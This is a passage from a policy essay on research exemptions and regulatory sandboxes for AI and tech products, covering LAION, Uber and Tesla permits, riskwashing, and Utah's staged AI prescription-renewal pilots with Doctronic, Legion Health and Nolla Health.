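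Finally, the exemption should end if the evidence does not arrive. American drug regulation shows what can happen when an approval lasts until the regulator withdraws it. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, on limited evidence and the condition that the company complete a further trial. That trial showed no benefit in 2019. The drug stayed on the market until April 2023 because the FDA had to go through a long procedure to remove it. With an automatic end date, the company would have had to make the case for keeping the drug on the market.

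### A model clause

A bare statement of purpose might read: "The company will operate the pilot for the purpose of research into automated prescribing." A company could comply without recording a single result, because the sentence describes only a motive. PredictIt's relief, for instance, rested partly on the market's academic purpose. For a hypothetical state, a binding version might read:

> The pilot will test whether patients have more medication problems within 90 days when the system approves their renewals than when a clinician does. The agency will choose an independent evaluator and pay it from money the company deposits before the pilot starts. The evaluator will define "medication problem", publish its analysis plan before the first renewal, and randomly assign consenting patients to the two groups. The company will keep every request, every output and a record of the software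 version for three years, and will give the agency and the evaluator access within two working days of being asked. The evaluator will obtain pharmacy and hospital records directly. It will publish its results, whatever they are, within 60 days of the last follow-up. The company may ask it to leave out trade secrets, but not results or incidents. The exemption ends after six months unless the agency confirms in writing that the evaluator has received complete interim data. If it ends, the company will take no new requests and will transfer its patients to a clinician.

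The weak point is cost, since a small company may not be able to afford to follow 6,200 patients. The state could pay part of the bill, or replace the control group with a baseline from insurance records. A baseline is cheaper but less reliable, because patients who choose an automated service may be younger or healthier than those who don't. The six-month deadline should also allow one short extension, with the reason made public, because a hospital might send its records late through no fault of the company.

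### When a pilot is research on people

A pilot run under this clause would look much like a medical trial, so it is reasonable to ask whether participants should have the same protections. The Common Rule, the main set of US rules on human research, defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". It defines a human subject as a living person about whom an investigator either obtains and uses information through an intervention or interaction, or obtains or uses identifiable private information.

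The model clause seems to meet both definitions, because the evaluator assigns patients to groups and studies their records, and the state wants an answer that will apply to people outside the pilot. A better research condition generally makes it harder to argue that the pilot isn't research.

Even so, the Common Rule might not apply to a company that funds its own research, because it mainly covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund. The FDA has separate rules for clinical investigations of drugs and medical devices, which can apply regardless of who pays. A few states go further. Maryland, for example, requires all human research there to follow the federal standard.

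Facebook's experiment on its users' emotions shows how a study can fall outside a university's ethics oversight even when the university's researchers take part. For a week in 2012, the company changed how many positive or negative posts appeared in the news feeds of 689,003 people, to see whether their own posts would change. Two of the three researchers who published the results in 2014 had worked on the study at Cornell University. Cornell's ethics board decided that the project did not come under its programme because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. The journal's editors later expressed concern that the company might not have fully followed the principles of informed consent.

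An ethics board would check that the company had reduced the risks as far as it reasonably could, and that the likely benefits and the knowledge gained justified the remaining risks. It would also look at how the company chose its participants. To get their consent, the company would have to tell people that they were taking part in research, what might go wrong, what the alternatives were, and that they could leave without penalty. People seldom learn all this from a product's terms of service.

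Companies have a serious argument for keeping product pilots outside this system. They test changes constantly, and requiring a board to approve each one would slow down harmless improvements. It would also be odd to require review when a company gives a new feature to half its users and measures the difference, but not when it gives the feature to everybody. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer calls the intuition behind such a rule the A/B illusion. People object to comparing two practices even when they would accept either one by itself.

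This argument is much weaker for a capped exemption, because the company could not lawfully give the product to everyone and the state has removed a protection partly to find out what happens. An agency can write ethics review into the agreement, whether or not federal law requires it, and match the review to the risk. An AI system that answers questions about parking permits might need an hour of a reviewer's time, while a prescribing system should go before a full board.

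Independent review and public notice matter more for bystanders, such as a pedestrian who passes a test car, because consent doesn't help them. One contributor to the CybeRights Center note argued that people harmed by a sandboxed system they never agreed to test should have a clear way to hold the state liable. Liability would give the state a financial reason to enforce its own caps, although it might make officials reluctant to approve useful pilots.

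### "For research use only"

Many laws are more lenient towards research, so the research label is valuable to companies. The AI Act, for example, excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research. But a product can be sold for research and then used for something else.

American makers of laboratory tests have long faced this problem. A company does not need FDA clearance to sell a diagnostic product that is still in the research phase if the label reads "For Research Use Only. Not for use in diagnostic procedures." Some clinical laboratories bought these products and used them to diagnose patients anyway. In 2011 the FDA proposed guidance telling manufacturers not to sell to laboratories they knew were doing this. The proposal met strong objections, partly because laboratories had used these products to build tests that patients relied on.

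The final 2013 guidance dropped that instruction. Instead, the FDA said it would consider all the circumstances, such as whether a manufacturer advertised to clinical laboratories or helped them validate the product for diagnosis. A research label therefore does not protect a company that promotes medical use. But a manufacturer that stays quiet about how its customers use the product is in a stronger position than under the draft.

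The FDA reasoned similarly about drugs in December 2024, when it warned several online sellers of weight-loss compounds marked for research. The sellers had made claims on their websites about the compounds' effects on the human body, and the agency treated those claims as evidence of the compounds' real purpose. An official running an AI pilot can go further than the 2013 guidance by making the company report who its customers are and what they use the product for.

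### The LAION dataset

A dataset made for research can also end up in commercial products without anyone breaking its terms. In 2022, the German non-profit LAION released LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.85 billion links to images with matching descriptions. Its datasheet warned that the uncurated dataset was solely for research and should not be used to put a model into production. But LAION released its data under an open licence that allows commercial use, so the warning had little legal force. The project's sponsors included Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion.

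Knowing Machines' *Models All the Way* reports that developers largely ignored the warning, and that Stable Diffusion and Midjourney were both trained partly on LAION-5B. LAION's researchers had contacted the University of Washington, which told them that the work needed no ethics review because the data were public and the researchers did not intervene with the people in the pictures. The Stanford researcher David Thiel later found links to child sexual abuse images in the dataset. He told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded all of it had such material unless they had taken extraordinary steps to avoid it.

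The German copyright lawsuit began after LAION downloaded a photographer's picture from a stock agency's website, which prohibited bots, to check whether the picture matched its description. The photographer sued for an order to stop the copying. EU law has two relevant exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find information such as patterns. Research organisations can rely on one even if the copyright owner objects. Anyone can rely on the other unless the owner has opted out in a machine-readable form.

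In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION under the research exception. It held that building a dataset could count as research because it was a step toward later discoveries, and that LAION's purpose was non-commercial because LAION gave the dataset away. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) explains that the exception would not have applied if a company had both decisive influence over LAION and preferential access to its results. The court saw no evidence of that. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Kneschke vs. LAION*, LAION had acknowledged that a company provided computing resources in its early days, but the court did not evaluate this.

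The photographer lost again in December 2025, when the Hamburg appeal court ruled that both exceptions protected LAION. According to the court's press release, Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), the dataset counted as applied research, and commercial developers' ability to use it made no difference unless a company had decisive influence. The court also found that the agency's ban on bots didn't count as an opt-out because it was not machine-readable when LAION downloaded the picture in 2021. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), which reproduces the Federal Court of Justice's announcement of a further appeal, adds that the appeal court considered open-source work by nature available to everyone, including businesses.

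The Federal Court heard the case on 3 September 2026. According to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, the presiding judge confirmed that the download was legally a copy, which left the question of whether an exception justified it. He also said that the court would have to refer any open question of EU law to the European Court of Justice. Preiss's *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (2026) reported that a referral looked likely. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December as the date of the decision.

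None of these rulings settles whether a company may train a commercial model on such a dataset. In another case, a Munich court held in November 2025 that the general exception covers copying to assemble training data but not the training itself, according to the headnotes published by Gesetze Bayern (2025). An appeal is pending. But on 3 November 2026, an adviser to the European Court of Justice said the general exception usually covers training if the developer has lawful access to the works (Cornelißen, 2026, *EuGH-Gutachten*). His opinion doesn't bind the court.

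The Hamburg LAION case shows that an exemption can depend on who does the research without restricting who profits from it, though the courts did not find that LAION was a front for a company. Such an exemption may be good policy for copyright, where free access to datasets benefits the public. But a regulator that relaxes a safety rule for research will usually also want to control how the results are used. It can require a new permission before anyone uses the pilot's data or model in a commercial product, and ask who funded the work and what they received in return.

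### Getting around the limits

If each company may serve 1,000 users, one with five subsidiaries might apply five times to get a larger cap. US crowdfunding rules, which let a business raise up to $5 million a year from the public under simplified requirements, address a similar problem by counting money raised by every company under the same control toward the limit. An AI exemption can copy this, but it should also address separate companies that use the same underlying model, since one flaw could affect them all. A second cap on total use of the model would work better than making those companies share a single company's cap, because the first applicant could use all of it.

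When the cap applies to each person, repeat accounts let someone exceed it. They also spoil the research, because the same person might be in both the test group and the comparison group. The company has little reason to look for repeat accounts if they bring in revenue. A small audit can detect them. If one account in 20 is a duplicate, checking the identities behind 100 random accounts has a 99% chance of finding at least one.

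People often stop just below a threshold. France imposes extra duties on businesses with 50 employees, and unusually many businesses there have 49. Staying under a limit is legitimate in itself, since the limit is meant to keep activities small. It becomes a problem when someone rearranges an activity without making it smaller. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so federal law makes it a crime to split a larger sum to avoid the report.

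Companies can also game an agreement test like Legion's by choosing the order of the cases. A company could begin with patients on one simple drug and leave the complicated cases until the physicians have stopped checking in advance. The agreement rate would be accurate for the simple cases but nearly useless for judging the complicated ones. The regulator can prevent this by setting the mix of cases, or by restarting the full checks for each new group of drugs.

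### Uber, Tesla and the definition of "autonomous"

One effective way around a permit rule is to describe the product so that the rule does not apply. On 14 December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in self-driving Volvos without a state testing permit. A permit cost $150, and 20 companies already had one. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) wrote to Uber the same day and told it to stop until it had a permit.

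Uber argued that its cars did not meet the vehicle code's definition of autonomous technology, which is technology with the capability to drive "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". It said its cars could not drive this way, because an employee sat behind the wheel and monitored them. It compared them to Teslas, which anyone could drive without a permit.

California's testing rules at the time required every test car to have a driver ready to take over. If that driver's presence meant a car was not autonomous, as this argument held, nobody would have needed a testing permit. Under the state's reading, which was based on what the technology could do, the permit rule still applied to these cars. On 21 December the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars, and the company moved them to Arizona. It obtained a California permit the following March.

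Arizona had few rules on testing. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, while the employee behind the wheel was looking at a phone. Federal investigators named the employee's inattention as the probable cause and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as a contributing factor. California had enforced its definition, but it could not stop Uber from moving its tests to a state with weaker limits.

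Tesla fared better with the same definition. In late 2020 it told the DMV that its new system for driving on city streets was Level 2 on the industry's scale of automation, meaning the human driver must supervise it constantly. It expected the finished version to stay at Level 2. The DMV accepted that the system fell outside its rules for autonomous vehicles, so customers could use it on public roads without a testing permit. The state therefore didn't get the reports on collisions and how often a human had to take over that it required from permit holders. In January 2022 the DMV told a state senator that it was reconsidering, citing software updates, videos of dangerous use and federal investigations.

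Meanwhile, Tesla was selling the system to customers as "Full Self-Driving". The DMV began a separate case over this marketing in 2022. In December 2025, it adopted a judge's finding that the marketing had misled consumers, but put the resulting suspension on hold to let Tesla correct its advertising.

Tesla's classification was more defensible than Uber's, because Tesla's system did require supervision and its drivers were customers rather than employees testing a prototype. But the definition let a company make weaker claims about a product to the regulator than to buyers. An agency can reduce this problem by treating a company's advertising as evidence of what the product does. It can also base the rule on something it can observe, such as how many miles the car covers without human input, and review the classification after each major update.

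### Who applies, and who gets in

Even if every participant follows the terms, a pilot's results may not predict how the rest of the market would perform. Suppose 100 companies could use a waiver and the ten most careful ones apply. Their systems make 200 harmful errors per million uses, and the other 90 companies' systems make 2,000. If the state dropped the rule for everyone, and all 100 companies had the same number of uses, the overall rate would be 1,820 per million, about nine times the rate in the pilot.

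The bias can also run the other way. A company with an excellent product may be able to comply with the existing rule, while one with a weaker product needs relief. Officials can't tell from the pilot's results which way the bias runs. Asking each applicant why it cannot comply helps, as does comparing applicants with other companies on something measured before the pilot, such as complaints. If there are more suitable applicants than places, a lottery would let the regulator compare those admitted with those turned away, though the comparison wouldn't cover companies that never applied.

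Regulators also select who takes part. CIPL's *Learning from Practice* (2025), a study by a data-policy think tank with corporate members, finds that sandboxes commonly look for real innovation, benefits to society, an unclear legal position and readiness for testing. These criteria are sensible for picking promising projects, but they tend to exclude the badly prepared companies that a general change in the law would also let in. The CybeRights Center note warns against criteria that favour well-resourced applicants seeking something close to an official endorsement.

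That endorsement can be worth more than the legal relief. CIPL lists easier fundraising among the benefits of sandboxes, since a regulator's involvement can make investors and consumers more confident. Knight and Mitchell warn in *The Sandbox Paradox* that sandboxes may be unfair to competitors, who remain under the ordinary rules. Utah restricts advertising by sandbox participants, but even a ban on advertising would not stop news coverage or private presentations to investors.

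### The riskwashing critique

Brown and Piroska (2021), in *Governing Fintech and Fintech as Governance*, argue that sandboxes can mislead the public about risk. They call this "riskwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. A regulator riskwashes when it makes a company's product seem safer through activities that only superficially resemble a real effort to assess and reduce its risks. Their example is the UK's financial sandbox.

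Brown and Piroska give three reasons to doubt that a financial sandbox test can establish that a product is safe. A test on a small number of selected customers cannot show what would happen to the financial system if millions used the product. The regulator and the company talk mostly in private, so they can shape what outsiders learn about the risks. The regulator's staff also help develop the product during the test, which makes it hard for them to judge it independently at the end. Brown and Piroska want to give more people the power to block a product at more points in the process.

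The evidence for this is mainly about how the sandbox works. The UK regulator's sandbox team declined to answer detailed questions, so the research relied on the regulator's publications and on work by journalists and advisory firms. The research did not measure whether customers took admission as a sign of safety, or whether products from the sandbox did more harm than others. The UK sandbox also had protections, including limits on customer numbers and a requirement that companies compensate customers for losses.

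CIPL defends the close cooperation that Brown and Piroska criticise, though it does not reply to them directly. In its view, regulators learn about unfamiliar technology by working with the people who build it, and companies can fix legal problems before launch. It recommends clear entry and exit criteria and published exit reports. It concedes that outsiders may see sandboxes as a privilege for a few companies, and that exit reports achieve little if nobody uses the lessons.

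Openness is a good answer to the complaint about private discussions but a weaker answer to the other two. A regulator that has spent a year improving a product has a stake in the product's success, even if it publishes everything. The people who evaluate the result should therefore not be the people who helped the company, as in the model clause. No small pilot can measure effects on a whole market, so the exit report should state that the test did not cover them. The regulator should also avoid words like "approved" or "graduated" for a company that has only completed a test.

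### Warning signs and countermeasures

| Warning sign | What may be happening | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| The agreement gives a research purpose but no question | The company wants relief and has no plan to produce evidence | Fix the question, comparison and deadline before the pilot starts |
| The company changes its main measure halfway through | The original results were poor | Have the evaluator publish results on the original measure |
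| Reports contain percentages but no underlying records | The company is leaving out cases or choosing a flattering definition | Audit random records and compare them with an outside source |
| Customers use a research product for ordinary business | The research label is a way into the market | Require reports on actual use and a new permission for commercial use |
| A funder gets early or exclusive access to a non-profit's results | A company is using the non-profit's research status | Require disclosure of funding and equal access to results |
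| Several applicants share an owner, an address or a model | One activity is using several caps | Count affiliates together and cap total use of a shared model |
| Many accounts share a device or payment card | People are avoiding a per-person cap | Check the identities behind a random sample of accounts |
| Early cases are much simpler than later ones | The company is saving difficult cases until review ends | Set the mix of cases and restart review for each new group |
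| The company describes the product differently to regulators and customers | It is trying to avoid a permit rule | Define the product by what it does and treat advertising as evidence |
| Participants have better safety records than other companies | The results will not apply to the wider market | Compare participants with other companies before changing the rule |
| Investor material calls the pilot an official approval | The company is using admission as an endorsement | Require a standard statement that admission is not a finding of safety |

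## Running a pilot in stages: AI prescribing in Utah

Utah's AI office signed its first mitigation agreement on 2 December 2024 with ElizaChat, which makes a mental wellness app that schools can offer to teenagers. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*, the company got 30 days to correct the app if it had conversations that require a licensed therapist. Another early agreement, with Dentacor, covered software that helps diagnose certain dental conditions, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. The agreement with Doctronic went further, because it would eventually let an AI system renew a prescription before any clinician reviewed the request.

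### What the state agreed to

The contract between the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic and the state's Division of Professional Licensing took effect on 24 October 2025, when the last party signed. While the contract lasts, the division will not treat the system's prescription renewals as practising without a licence. The division also treats the system as meeting some telehealth providers' duties, such as documenting a patient's history, as long as it follows the steps in Doctronic's proposal. The system is exempt from the usual telehealth duty to create a medical record and make it available to the patient.

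Every renewal names a licensed clinician who works for Doctronic as the prescriber. The division promised not to discipline these clinicians merely for being the named prescriber, provided they have no direct contact with the patient or another health care provider, which makes it less clear who is accountable. In its public answers about the pilots, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy states that licensed professionals are responsible for what each tool does and that their licensing standards are "untouched", but the Doctronic contract suspends enforcement of several of those standards against the named prescriber. An injured patient could still sue, but the licensing division has given up its usual means of punishing a clinician who agrees to be named on renewals without reading them.

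The list of about 190 drugs excludes controlled substances and all injectable drugs. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that the company had removed the injectables for safety. Doctronic may not sell patients' data or use it for advertising, even in anonymous form. It also needs the office's written approval to mention the agreement in advertising or to the media.

Either the office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time for any reason. If Doctronic breaks a term, the office can first ask for a plan to fix the problem. If the plan is inadequate, the agreement becomes void and the division can enforce the ordinary rules again.

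### How the system handles a renewal

A patient first creates a free account and proves their identity through an outside company that meets a federal standard for remote identity checks. The identity check also stops one person from collecting extra refills through several accounts. The patient then photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system reads the drug, dose and patient's name from the picture, and refuses the request if the name does not match the verified identity.

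Next, the system looks up the patient's prescriptions through Surescripts, a network that carries prescription data between American doctors and pharmacies. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it sends the case to a physician. Otherwise it asks the patient why they take the drug, whether it is working, and whether they have had side effects, new illnesses or allergies. It also asks about their other drugs, their supplements, and any laboratory tests they should have had.

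If the answers fit the clinical guidelines, the system sends the renewal to the patient's pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI. Complicated or contradictory cases go to a physician. The pharmacist can also refer any renewal to a Doctronic physician, and the patient can ask for a human at any point. Before the process starts, Doctronic must tell patients that they are dealing with AI, how it will use their data and where they can complain to the state.

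The checks on identity and dose are strong because they rely on outside records, but the medical checks are weaker. Surescripts data can show that a patient collected a blood pressure drug, but not that the patient's kidneys have since begun to fail. For that, the system depends largely on what the patient knows and remembers to mention.

### The three stages

For the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy and can stop a mistake. For the next 1,000 patients, the system sends the renewal first and a physician reviews it afterwards. The physician can still call the patient, who may by then have started taking the drug. After that, physicians review between 5% and 10% of renewals each month, and the company analyses the escalated cases every quarter. (Fierce Healthcare described the second stage as a check on 10% of cases, but the signed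 contract requires a review of every one.)

In the first stage, the contract's measures are how many requests the system approves, how often physicians agree, and how many renewals reach the pharmacy. The second stage adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a human, and the third adds patient satisfaction and speed. The contract sets no minimum for any of these measures. Doctronic could therefore have reached its 250th patient with a poor agreement rate without failing any written standard, and officials would have had to decide for themselves what was good enough.

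The later agreement with Legion Health does set pass marks. Legion and its investors know in advance what result will keep the company from advancing, and the state does not have to defend a number it chose after seeing the data. The office has since made pass marks its usual practice, and it states in its public answers that missing a benchmark "stops the advance" rather than merely lengthening the stage.

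| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew about 190 common drugs | Renew psychiatric maintenance drugs | Diagnose acne and prescribe creams and gels |
| Physician checks before issue | First 250 patients, later changed to 250 prescriptions in each drug group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Physician checks afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | 500 patients |
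| Later checks | 5–10% of renewals each month | Monthly random sample | Weekly sample |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure in the signed contract | Above 98%, then above 99% | At least 95%, with no missed safety stops |

The state later changed the rule for leaving the first stage. Doctronic now has to fill 250 prescriptions within a drug group before that group can move to the next stage, and it still needs the office's approval. Under the old rule, 250 patients who mostly took blood pressure pills could have ended advance review for blood thinners as well.

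The new rule will keep uncommon drugs in the first stage for a long time. If a group accounts for 2% of renewals, the company must fill about 12,500 prescriptions overall before that group reaches 250. The delay is reasonable because there would otherwise be little evidence about those drugs. However, a group can include drugs with very different risks. The contract's drug list puts aspirin in the same class as the blood thinner apixaban. If the state uses those classes, easy aspirin renewals could count towards releasing apixaban from review.

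The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objected to the whole design in a letter to the office in May, because human review becomes episodic as the stages advance. The size of the monthly sample shows why that is a concern. Suppose the system renews 2,000 prescriptions in a month and four of them contain a serious mistake. The chance that a 5% sample includes at least one of the four is

1 − 0.95^4 ≈ 19%

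A 10% sample raises the chance to 34%. If the same number of mistakes occurs every month, the 5% sample has a 71% chance of including at least one of the 24 mistakes within six months. Sampling can therefore reveal a lasting fault, but slowly, and it does little for the patients harmed in the meantime. Reviewing every renewal of the most dangerous drugs and a small share of the rest would catch more of the serious mistakes in the same number of physician hours.

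### The first five months

KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah* puts the start of live operation in December 2025. The state announced the programme on 6 January 2026 and published the first five months' results in May, with every renewal still going through a physician. Applied to 1,000 imaginary requests, the percentages give these numbers:

| Result | Requests out of 1,000 |
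|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | **720** |
| First physician agreed | 655 |
| First physician wanted more information, second approved the renewal | 43 |
| Neither physician approved the renewal on the information available | 22 |
| **AI sent the case to a physician** | **280** |
| Physician agreed that the case needed more information | 193 |
| Physician found the AI overly cautious | 87 |

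The first physician agreed with the system about 85% of the time across both kinds of decision. Among the disagreements, the 87 overly cautious cases each required the patient to have a telehealth appointment that a physician thought unnecessary, which takes time but is fairly safe. The 65 renewals that the first physician questioned matter more for safety, because in the second stage all of them would have gone to the pharmacy before anyone checked them.

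Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on an economics blog, called the results "very reasonable" and quoted the state's view that caution is welcome in a new system. That assessment is fair but limited, because the results were published as percentages without the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare called the sample small. If there were 100 requests, the 91% agreement rate would be based on about 72 recommendations, and the true rate could plausibly be from 82% to 96%. With 1,000 requests, the range would be 89% to 93%.

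The reviewing physicians also worked for Doctronic, which needed good results to reach the next stage, though they may well have been honest and careful. The office has since started an independent review. Its slides for the medical board, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, list outside validation of the reported data among the changes to the pilot.

According to the same slides, clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. The five-month figures cannot establish this, because the second physician saw only the disputed renewals. Under its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now expects companies to publish a quarterly report that compares disagreement between the AI and physicians with the missing baseline, disagreement among physicians.

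The results also do not show what happened to patients. They include no rates of side effects or hospital visits, and no comparison with patients who renewed through their usual doctor. They do not show whether patients took their medicine more regularly, which the state hoped the service would help them do.

### The medical board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended in a letter that the state suspend the programme immediately. The board advises the licensing division on medicine, and 11 of its 14 members signed the letter. They argued that every refill requires a clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without that judgement can stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

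They also complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. The letter dates the agreement to 6 January, the day of the public announcement, although the parties had signed it more than ten weeks earlier. Yet Doctronic had presented the pilot in its proposal as a chance for the board to learn, and had promised to share the results with it.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the division and the AI office replied that a physician was approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the office could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They denied that the state had any financial interest in the outcome and complained that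 the board should have approved its letter in a public meeting.

The reply was a good argument against an emergency suspension, since nobody had reported a serious injury and a physician could still stop each renewal. It was a weaker answer to the board's medical objection, because that physician relied on what the AI had collected. It also did not address the later stages, when physicians would no longer check renewals in advance. Its reference to missed benchmarks was less meaningful than it seemed, because the contract set no pass marks.

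The state largely conceded on consultation. It invited the board to review the pilot's data and comment on future proposals. The two sides then set up a joint working group, which now receives new clinical proposals before they are approved. If the office had done this in 2025, it might have avoided a public dispute and learned about the riskiest drugs on the list before the launch.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians and medical students, wrote to the board in June with its Utah chapter to express concern about the pilot and urge the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello had raised related points in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions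 in New Pilot*, she credited the state with meaningful guardrails but found little evidence from before the launch and unresolved questions about accountability. She called for independent evaluation and public reporting, both of which the state has since begun to require.

### The memorandum on health records

Critics also objected that Doctronic's system did not have access to patients' full medical records. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy responded in May with its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which sets out three options.

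Option A would allow a renewal only if Doctronic obtained the patient's record from another provider or the patient accepted a free telehealth appointment. Under Option B, which the office chose, Doctronic would recommend these steps on the first or second visit but still serve patients who declined both, after recording their reasons. Option C would change nothing.

It mainly argues that ordinary care often falls short of Option A too. Emergency doctors frequently prescribe without a full record, and busy clinics approve refills with little review. Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the amount last dispensed, based on the pharmacy's own records. The office also worried about access to care, citing an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

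The memorandum acknowledges a gap in the comparison with ordinary care, where an emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may know them. Old test results and notes matter most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic treats. The point about access is weaker than it looks, because Option A would have excluded only those patients without a record who refused a free appointment.

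The office also reasoned that the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine lab tests. But the list includes levothyroxine, which doctors adjust using thyroid tests, and metformin, which the memorandum itself gives as an example of a drug for which kidney results matter. The office chose Option B partly because physicians were reviewing every renewal in the first stage. That reason no longer applies once the stage ends, so the office should reconsider the choice before then.

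The memorandum is stronger on individual drugs. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had named several that worried them, and the office proposed specific safeguards for each:

- **Blood thinners and clopidogrel:** Before each refill, the system asks about bleeding, signs of a stroke, new painkillers and planned surgery. Any positive answer goes to a physician. The first refill lasts 30 days, a physician sees the patient at about day 90 and twice a year after that, and current laboratory results must be on file.
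- **Steroids such as prednisone:** The system may not renew short courses by itself. Long-term users see a physician at day 60 and then every three months.
- **Chlorthalidone, a diuretic:** The patient needs a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90.
- **Flecainide, a heart rhythm drug:** The office proposed removing it from the list, along with similar drugs.

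The state did remove flecainide, which can itself cause dangerous heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills. Butalbital can cause dependence, and the list was supposed to contain only drugs with little potential for abuse. Experts had checked the list before launch and missed both drugs, which suggests that officials should publish a draft list and invite objections before the first patient joins.

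The office found another problem in Doctronic's terms of service. The contract with the state preserved patients' right to sue, but in its own terms the company declared that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A court might have refused to enforce these terms, but an injured patient could have read them and decided not to sue. The office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals, and it now bars participants from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm. It also asks applicants for their customer terms and insurance policies before signing.

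Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI, but the policy does not settle who would be liable. Mello told Marketplace in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts had not yet decided whether a company behind such a system bears the same responsibility as a doctor.

### The expansion of October 2026

On 5 October, Utah announced three more health pilots and a role for outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). August AI will handle routine prescription refills, much like Doctronic. Expect Fitness will assess adult women and design pelvic floor exercise programmes for them. Neither of these two pilots had started by 8 October, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

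The third company, Nolla Health, has an app that diagnoses acne from photographs and structured questions and then issues a first prescription, which the earlier prescribing pilots prohibited. It may prescribe mild drugs that patients put on their skin, such as azelaic acid, but not pills. It must turn away or refer minors, pregnant or breastfeeding patients and anyone with severe acne. The app can only choose from treatment plans that people approved in advance.

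Nolla's system has a harder task than Doctronic's because no clinician has examined the patient before, whereas Doctronic's patients already have a doctor's diagnosis and prescription. But a wrong acne cream will usually do less damage than a wrongly renewed blood thinner. Utah has in effect accepted a higher chance of error in exchange for less severe harm, which is a sensible way to introduce AI diagnosis.

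Nolla's one-year pilot ends on 5 October 2027. In the first stage, which covers 100 patients, physicians approve each prescription in advance. In the second, which covers 500 patients, the system prescribes by itself and a physician checks the results daily. After that, physicians check a sample each week. The state's general description of such pilots differs in places. Under that description, two independent physicians must approve each early prescription, then reviews are weekly, and later there are monthly audits of at least 10% of cases. Nolla and the state should settle which version applies, since patients and reviewers will want to know.

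To advance, a diagnostic pilot needs at least 95% agreement with physicians and no missed "hard stops", the cases that the system must always refuse or refer. The 95% threshold is lower than Legion's, but the combined test may be better. It allows for harmless disagreement, such as two dermatologists reasonably choosing different creams, but not for clear failures, such as prescribing for a pregnant patient. Nolla itself reports that clinicians already agree with more than 96% of its recommendations, which is only slightly above the threshold.

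The state has also tightened incident reporting. Companies running diagnostic pilots must report a severe injury, data breach or critical failure within 24 hours, and every case immediately returns to human review. Doctronic's original contract required the company to report injuries it learned of, but set no deadline.

Outside evaluators will vet new proposals, while technical auditors and academic health organisations study decision logs and try to break the safeguards. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Intermountain and University of Utah Health, two large health systems in the state, have signed on. Evaluation will need many people, as the office mentions about 40 new proposals in its slides and asks the medical board to help assess them. The office's advisory group includes Mello, but also a partner at an investment firm. Anyone who invests in health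 technology should stay out of decisions about companies they fund or compete with.

Nolla faces a separate risk under federal law, which Utah's approval cannot resolve. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether Nolla's app is a medical device and, if so, whether the FDA had authorised it before the pilot began.

### The end of the first year and the draft law

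Doctronic's initial term ran until 24 October 2026. The contract allows one extension of up to 12 months, which the company had to request at least 30 days before the term ended. In its public answers, the office says that renewal is not automatic and that it must decide on any continuation. No extension had been publicly reported by early December.

The one-year term left little time for three stages. It began at signature, at least five weeks before the first live renewal, and the pilot was still in its first stage seven months after the January announcement. Utah's current process allows an agreement to start after it is signed. Starting the term with the first patient would be better still, provided the contract also sets a launch deadline.

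On 24 November the office and Representative Dave Shallenberger published draft legislation for the 2027 session. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that the draft sorts clinical AI by what it does before a clinician decides. An assistive system may suggest a diagnosis but takes no clinical action until a licensed provider approves. A directive system acts under an approved written protocol, and a provider reviews the action later. An integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review.

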